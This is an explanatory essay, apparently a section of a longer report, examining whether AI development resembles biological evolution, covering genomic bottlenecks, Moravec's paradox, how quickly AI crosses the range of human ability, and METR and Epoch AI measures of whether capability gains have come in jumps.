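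Most of these factors are informed guesses. Tom Davidson, who wrote the analysis with Tom Houlden, says in a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that he asked people how large each gain might be and had others review the answers. He calls the limits "especially speculative" and accepts that the range should be wider. The first factor, the brain being undertrained, has the largest effect on the total. If the brain is not undertrained, which the figure for the eye suggests is possible, the uncut range falls from 4 to 14 orders of magnitude to about 3 to 9.

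*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* also considers gains from hardware. It estimates that better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude, starting from a projected GPT-6 trained with 10²⁹ operations. Forethought extrapolated that figure from earlier models long before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Better chips could add about 6 orders of magnitude. Making more chips could add 5 if they ran on solar energy collected on Earth, or 14 if they used all the Sun's output. The totals are 23 and 32 orders of magnitude.

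These are estimates of effective computation, and converting them into ability is much harder. Forethought uses a rough rule that doubling the computation in a human's lifetime of learning adds about 30 IQ points, so four orders of magnitude would add about 400. But IQ scores rank people against one another, and only about one person in 80 billion should score 200, so a gain of 400 points has no clear meaning.

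Ord doubts that even unlimited effective computation would make current designs better than people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and performance may level off where no such check exists. A system might also stop improving because nobody has written down the data it needs, or because neural networks fall short of what physics allows.

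## Whether AI development follows the course of evolution

Even if AI could become much more intelligent than humans, evolution is a guide to how it will do so only if developers' methods resemble natural selection in the relevant ways. We can test whether they do by comparing the two processes directly and by checking past predictions based on evolution against what AI systems have since done.

### Natural selection and training

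Developers train most neural networks by gradient descent, which works as follows:

1. The network processes some examples, such as passages of text, and a formula scores its errors to give the loss.
2. The computer calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss.
3. It adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. It repeats this with new examples, often hundreds of thousands of times.

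Natural selection has no equivalent of the second step. Mutations occur whether or not they would help, and an animal's number of offspring is a single measure of how well its whole genome works.

Random changes improve a large network much less than equally large steps in the best direction. In a network with n parameters, a small random step typically changes the loss by only 1/√n as much as a step of the same size in the best direction, and half of all random steps make the loss worse. With a billion parameters, 1/√n is about 1/32,000. Even the best of a million random steps typically gives only about five times that fraction of the improvement from a step in the best direction. A genome doesn't have a billion independent parameters, so we can't use this figure to convert years of evolution into days of training. But it is a reason to doubt that what took natural selection a long time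 will take developers a long time too.

Natural selection has its own advantage because it can change how a brain is built and how it learns, while gradient descent usually adjusts only the parameters of a design that people have already chosen.

| | Natural selection | Training a network |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genomes, through mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Parameters, in a calculated direction |
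| What decides which changes last | Number of descendants | Loss or reward |
| What passes to the next version | A genome of less than 1 gigabyte | Up to all the parameters, about 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion |
| Who chooses the goal | Nobody | Developers |

Christiano's objection to the argument from apes to humans depends on the fact that nobody chose evolution's goal, whereas developers choose theirs. As Ngo pointed out, developers can't always train for what they want, but they compare finished models and build on the most useful ones, which is closer to breeding maize than to natural selection.

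### How little a genome can hold

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) compares how much information the human genome can hold with how much it would take to list every connection in the brain. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, with at least 1,000 connections each. Specifying the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, which Zador rounds up to at least a million. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a list of its connections.

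Such rules can still produce elaborate behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like their biological parents'. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from innate wiring, and that this wiring also helps animals learn quickly.

He and his colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They trained a small network, the "genome", to generate the connection strengths of a larger one. On handwritten digits, a genome 322 times smaller than the larger network gave 94 per cent accuracy before any further training, compared with about 98 per cent for a fully trained network. On colour images of things such as cats and cars, a genome 92 times smaller gave 76 per cent, compared with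 89 per cent after full training.

The networks with a genome started ahead but then learned no faster than the others. When the task changed to recognising house numbers, generating only the early layers from the genome did help, slightly more than copying those layers directly. The experiment shows that a small code can pass on a useful ability. It is much weaker evidence that compressing information into a genome produces better learners. The compression was also about a thousand times less than a human brain would need.

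### Training as evolution, as a lifetime, or as both

Forecasts depend heavily on which biological process we compare with AI training. If training corresponds to evolution, it might need up to 10⁴¹ operations, by Cotra's estimate, far more than any run has used. If it corresponds to one person's learning, the requirement is much lower. Forethought estimates that 30 years of brain activity takes 10²⁴ operations. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times that, yet Grok 4 could not do everything a person can. If this second comparison is right, developers lack good enough learning methods or data, and they may need those more than they need more computing power.

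Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues against comparing AI training to evolution. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) In the comparison he rejects, people write an outer algorithm that automatically searches for an inner one. The search does most of the design work, so nobody understands how the inner algorithm operates. The inner algorithm is then the finished AI and works without the search. Similarly, evolution produced the human brain, but people can answer a hard question without any further evolution.

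Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the program that engineers write, a lifetime of learning to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained network. Engineers then take the place of evolution. He gives three main reasons to expect human-level AI to come about in this way:

- People directly invented the established learning methods. Automated search suits programs that are cheap to run but too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises lorries in photographs. Learning methods are expensive to run but rest on fairly simple principles.
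- A search over learning methods would be very slow if testing each one took a month. Ten years of consecutive tests would give 120 results. If each showed only whether a change was better or worse, the search would receive 120 bits, enough to tune some settings but far too few to design a learning method from nothing.
- A search can build inefficient versions of things that engineers already have. If the inner algorithm needs a memory, the search may assemble one out of matrix multiplications, which could run many orders of magnitude slower than the memory on the chip.

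Byrnes says the weakest part of his case is probably his argument that training won't produce a system that already knows a great deal and can also keep learning by itself. He thought GPT-3 had at least some of this ability, but he doubted that training would supply the rest, because the more a system knows at the start, the less it gains from learning. However, a document usually contains names, events and arguments that a model could not have learned from earlier reading, so a model that learns from the first half will predict the second half better. Language models have become good at using new information in their context windows, though they have not clearly met his stricter requirement of expanding their knowledge indefinitely without further training.

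If the inner system did meet this condition, its abilities might start to improve much faster than training had improved them. Soares and Pope disagree about this possibility. Under Byrnes's preferred comparison, a sudden gain would more likely come from people inventing a better learning method, and we could infer little about when they will do so from how long evolution took.

Zador thinks that training a neural network has to replace both evolution and learning within a lifetime. This would help explain why networks need so many more examples than children do, since children inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of selection. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning", the usual term for training on labelled examples.

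The gain available from better learning methods depends partly on how much children's fast learning relies on what they inherit. If it relies heavily on inheritance, even a perfect copy of the brain's learning method wouldn't match a child if it had only a child's experience to learn from. If people learn nearly all their knowledge within a lifetime, as Byrnes believes, the brain already uses a method far more efficient than current training, and discovering it might bring a large gain quickly.

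The two views conflict less than they seem to. Byrnes accepts that animals are born with impressive instincts, and denies only that they are born with a web of connected concepts. Zador's example of burrowing in mice is such an instinct. Nobody is born knowing chemistry, so Byrnes's view seems more accurate for the abilities that matter most in research. Innate wiring may still make those abilities easier to acquire.

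### Squirrels, zebras and ghosts

The dispute resurfaced in 2025, when Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models start from the wrong place (Patel, 2025). He argued that they learn what a person would say, whereas animals learn by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is only a thin layer on top.

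Patel replied with Henrich's argument that Arctic hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called such imitation a small addition to trial and error. If he is right, progress in language models is a poor guide to when AI will match people, because the important advance will be a system that keeps learning from its own experience. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build such systems, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

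In *Animals vs Ghosts*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) answered with the example of a zebra that can run after its mother within an hour or so of birth. A newborn that started by moving its muscles at random wouldn't get far, so he infers that evolution supplies most of the skill. Developers aren't going to rerun evolution, but they have a vast amount of human writing, so he calls pre-training "our crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gives a network a starting point before it learns by trial and error. Because language models imitate documents and never had to survive, he compares them to ghosts rather than animals.

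In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Patel, 2025), Patel objected that evolution gave people a way of finding knowledge, while pre-training gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that during pre-training a model memorises facts but also develops internal procedures for learning and solving problems. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep the procedures, because he thinks models rely too much on what they remember.

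The zebra is good evidence that a genome can supply a physical skill as complicated as running. But human babies can't walk, and they take many years to learn to reason, so the example does little to show that evolution supplies the abilities that language models get from text. If Karpathy is right that these models are a different kind of thing from animals, we also have no reason to expect them to acquire abilities in the order that animals did.

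### Whether the oldest skills are the hardest

If perception and movement are hard for machines because natural selection worked on these abilities for so long, as Moravec suggested, then machines should master the most recent human skills first. People now call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Zador quotes Moravec calling abstract thought a "new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

| Skill | Age of the skill in evolution | When machines matched skilled people |
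|---|---|---|
| Chess | Too recent for selection | 1997, against the world champion |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Vision is over 500 million years old | About 2015, on one standard test |
| Fluent writing | Language is probably less than 2 million years old | Early 2020s, for many everyday purposes |
| Handling varied household objects | Grasping hands are over 50 million years old | Not yet, at human reliability |

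Chess and household work fit the prediction, but recognising objects in photographs and writing don't. Vision is far older than language, yet machines became good at recognising objects several years before they could write a coherent page. Karpathy provided the human score on the standard photograph test by labelling 1,500 images in 2014. He got about 5 per cent wrong, and the best networks did better the next year.

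Movement is a mixed case too. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported that an autonomous drone had beaten human champions in races around a fixed course. Zador wrote in 2019 that nobody could build a machine to load a dishwasher. Robotics companies have since released videos of robots doing this, but videos the companies chose don't show how often the robots succeed in unfamiliar kitchens.

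The supply of training data explains the order in which AI has gained skills at least as well as evolutionary age does. The internet contains billions of labelled or captioned photographs and trillions of words, but no comparable record of hand movements and touch. Drones are easier to train in simulation than dishwashing robots because the physics of flight is easier to simulate than the physics of wet plates and cutlery. If data is the main constraint, robots should improve quickly once developers find a practical way to give them enough practice, even at skills that evolved long ago, whereas Moravec's evolutionary explanation implies that they should lag for longer.

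The famous examples may also exaggerate the pattern. People talk about tasks that are easy for us and hard for machines, or the reverse, but have little reason to mention tasks that are easy or hard for both.

Zador also inferred from the same history that AI was further from a mouse than a mouse is from a human, so human-level AI might follow soon after mouse-level AI. Instead, language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 without first acquiring the abilities of a mouse. As Patel remarked to Sutton, AI systems can solve mathematical problems that almost no animal can, but they lack every mammal's ability to keep learning throughout its life. Zador may still be right about the distance from mouse to human, but AI progress doesn't test his claim because developers didn't build mouse-level AI first.

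### How wide the human range is

Another prediction is that AI will cross the range between weak and expert human ability almost at once, without spending years as a useful but limited employee. All human brains are built to nearly the same design, so some people infer that this range is narrow.

Grace (2015) argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that the similarity of human brains doesn't imply that AI will cross the range of human ability quickly. In a yard full of rocket cars, some might barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Fixing one might take an afternoon because nearly all the work of designing a fast car is already done, whereas someone building a first car that can barely move still has all of that work ahead. Similarly, less able people may have the same good design as everyone else, but with more faults in it.

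Harmful mutations could produce such faults. In a simple model, each person inherits an average of U new harmful mutations, and each mutation reduces fitness by a fraction s. Eventually selection removes mutations as fast as new ones arise, and the average person then carries U/s of them, with a standard deviation of √(U/s). If U is 2 and s is 1 per cent, people carry 200 on average, and most carry between about 170 and 230. If some of these mutations affect the brain, people will differ in ability. The size of these differences depends on mutation and selection, so it isn't evidence of how hard it is for an engineer to improve a mind.

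A commenter objected that AI developers might also have a good design in poor repair, which they could fix quickly. Grace thought this would be strange, since so much effort goes into making the best systems work. But something similar happened in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on more text and it outperformed a model four times larger that had used about the same amount of computation. That gain was nowhere near large enough to take AI from the bottom to the top of the range of human ability.

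AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded, later estimated how long AI took to cross the range on particular tasks.

| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| *StarCraft*, a strategy video game | Untrained player to top professional | About 21 years |
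| Classifying photographs | Untrained person to trained person | About 3 years |

The chess figure is longer than the four decades usually given because AI Impacts ends the crossing when people could no longer win even occasionally, several years after the world champion's defeat in 1997. The results for games are strong evidence against the claim that the range of human ability must be narrow. Beginners and champions have brains of the same design, yet programmers needed half a century to get from beginner to champion chess.

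More recent crossings have been faster. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a set of competition mathematics problems on which language models scored about 7 per cent. A computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40 per cent, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90 per cent. Google's Minerva model reached 50 per cent in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95 per cent on a sample of the problems in September 2024. Models went from below the student's score to above the medallist's in less than four years, and covered most of that range in a little over two. Some of the problems may have appeared in the models' training text, and two people are a rough measure of the human range.

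Faster crossings of the human range don't support the inference from similar brains, because that inference would apply to chess as much as to mathematics. A better explanation for the speed is that developers now use far more money and computing power, and start from models that have already learned a great deal. The crossing has not been instantaneous across work as a whole either. Millions of people have used language models in their jobs since late 2022, and for much of that time the models were useful but limited assistants, a stage that the narrow-range argument ruled out.

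### Whether gains have come as a jump

The strongest speed arguments predict a discontinuity, so we need a measure that covers many models over several years. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses the time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve such as

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Epoch AI takes a different approach and combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

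| Model | Date | METR's 50% time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

The horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The value for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound, and METR's chart would not reliably show any jump in later models.

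Up to that limit, the horizon grew very fast but fairly steadily. In the January data, it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Other groups later estimated the recent doubling time at about four months. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, released six months apart, the horizon doubled every 88 to 104 days, depending on how much the correction lowers GPT-5's value. Claude Opus 4.6 was a large improvement, but in line with the trend since 2024.

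The Epoch index covers the later months. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. At that rate, a leading model should have scored about 166 in September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, less than a month ahead of the trend. Grace said in a reply to a comment on her essay that she was looking for discontinuities equal to at least about 15 years of earlier progress, and the index shows none close to that size.

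These results count against anyone who expected general AI ability to have jumped by now, and they favour Christiano's expectation that gains would be smooth while developers select for usefulness. They count only slightly against Soares, who expects a jump only from some future system and so could have predicted smooth gains until then. An average over many benchmarks can also hide a jump in a single skill. A steady rise in either measure could still have sudden effects, for example when the horizon first exceeds the length of a whole project that a company would otherwise pay someone to do.

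### Why fast progress doesn't confirm the evolutionary explanation

AI has improved quickly, as predicted both by people who argue from evolution and by many who extrapolated spending on chips. Suppose fast progress had an 80 per cent chance if the last stretch to human ability is intrinsically easy, and a 70 per cent chance if it isn't but companies invest heavily. Observing fast progress then multiplies the odds that the last stretch is easy by only 8/7.

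A better test would compare capability with the resources used rather than with time. If each tenfold increase in computation brought larger gains as systems approached human ability, that would be some evidence that the final progress to human level is easy. The speed-up in 2024 looks a little like this, because the computation used to train leading language models grew at about the same rate before and after. But OpenAI also introduced models trained to reason at length that year. Developers then began to use much more computation for reinforcement learning and for producing each answer, so growth in training runs alone understates the increase in resources.

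The view that AI is mainly catching up with human culture does differ in predicting that progress will slow once models have absorbed most of what people have written. The Epoch index showed no such slowdown up to September 2026. This is weak evidence against the idea that text gave AI a one-time gain and little else, though gains from training on problems with checkable answers may have replaced gains from text just as those began to run out.
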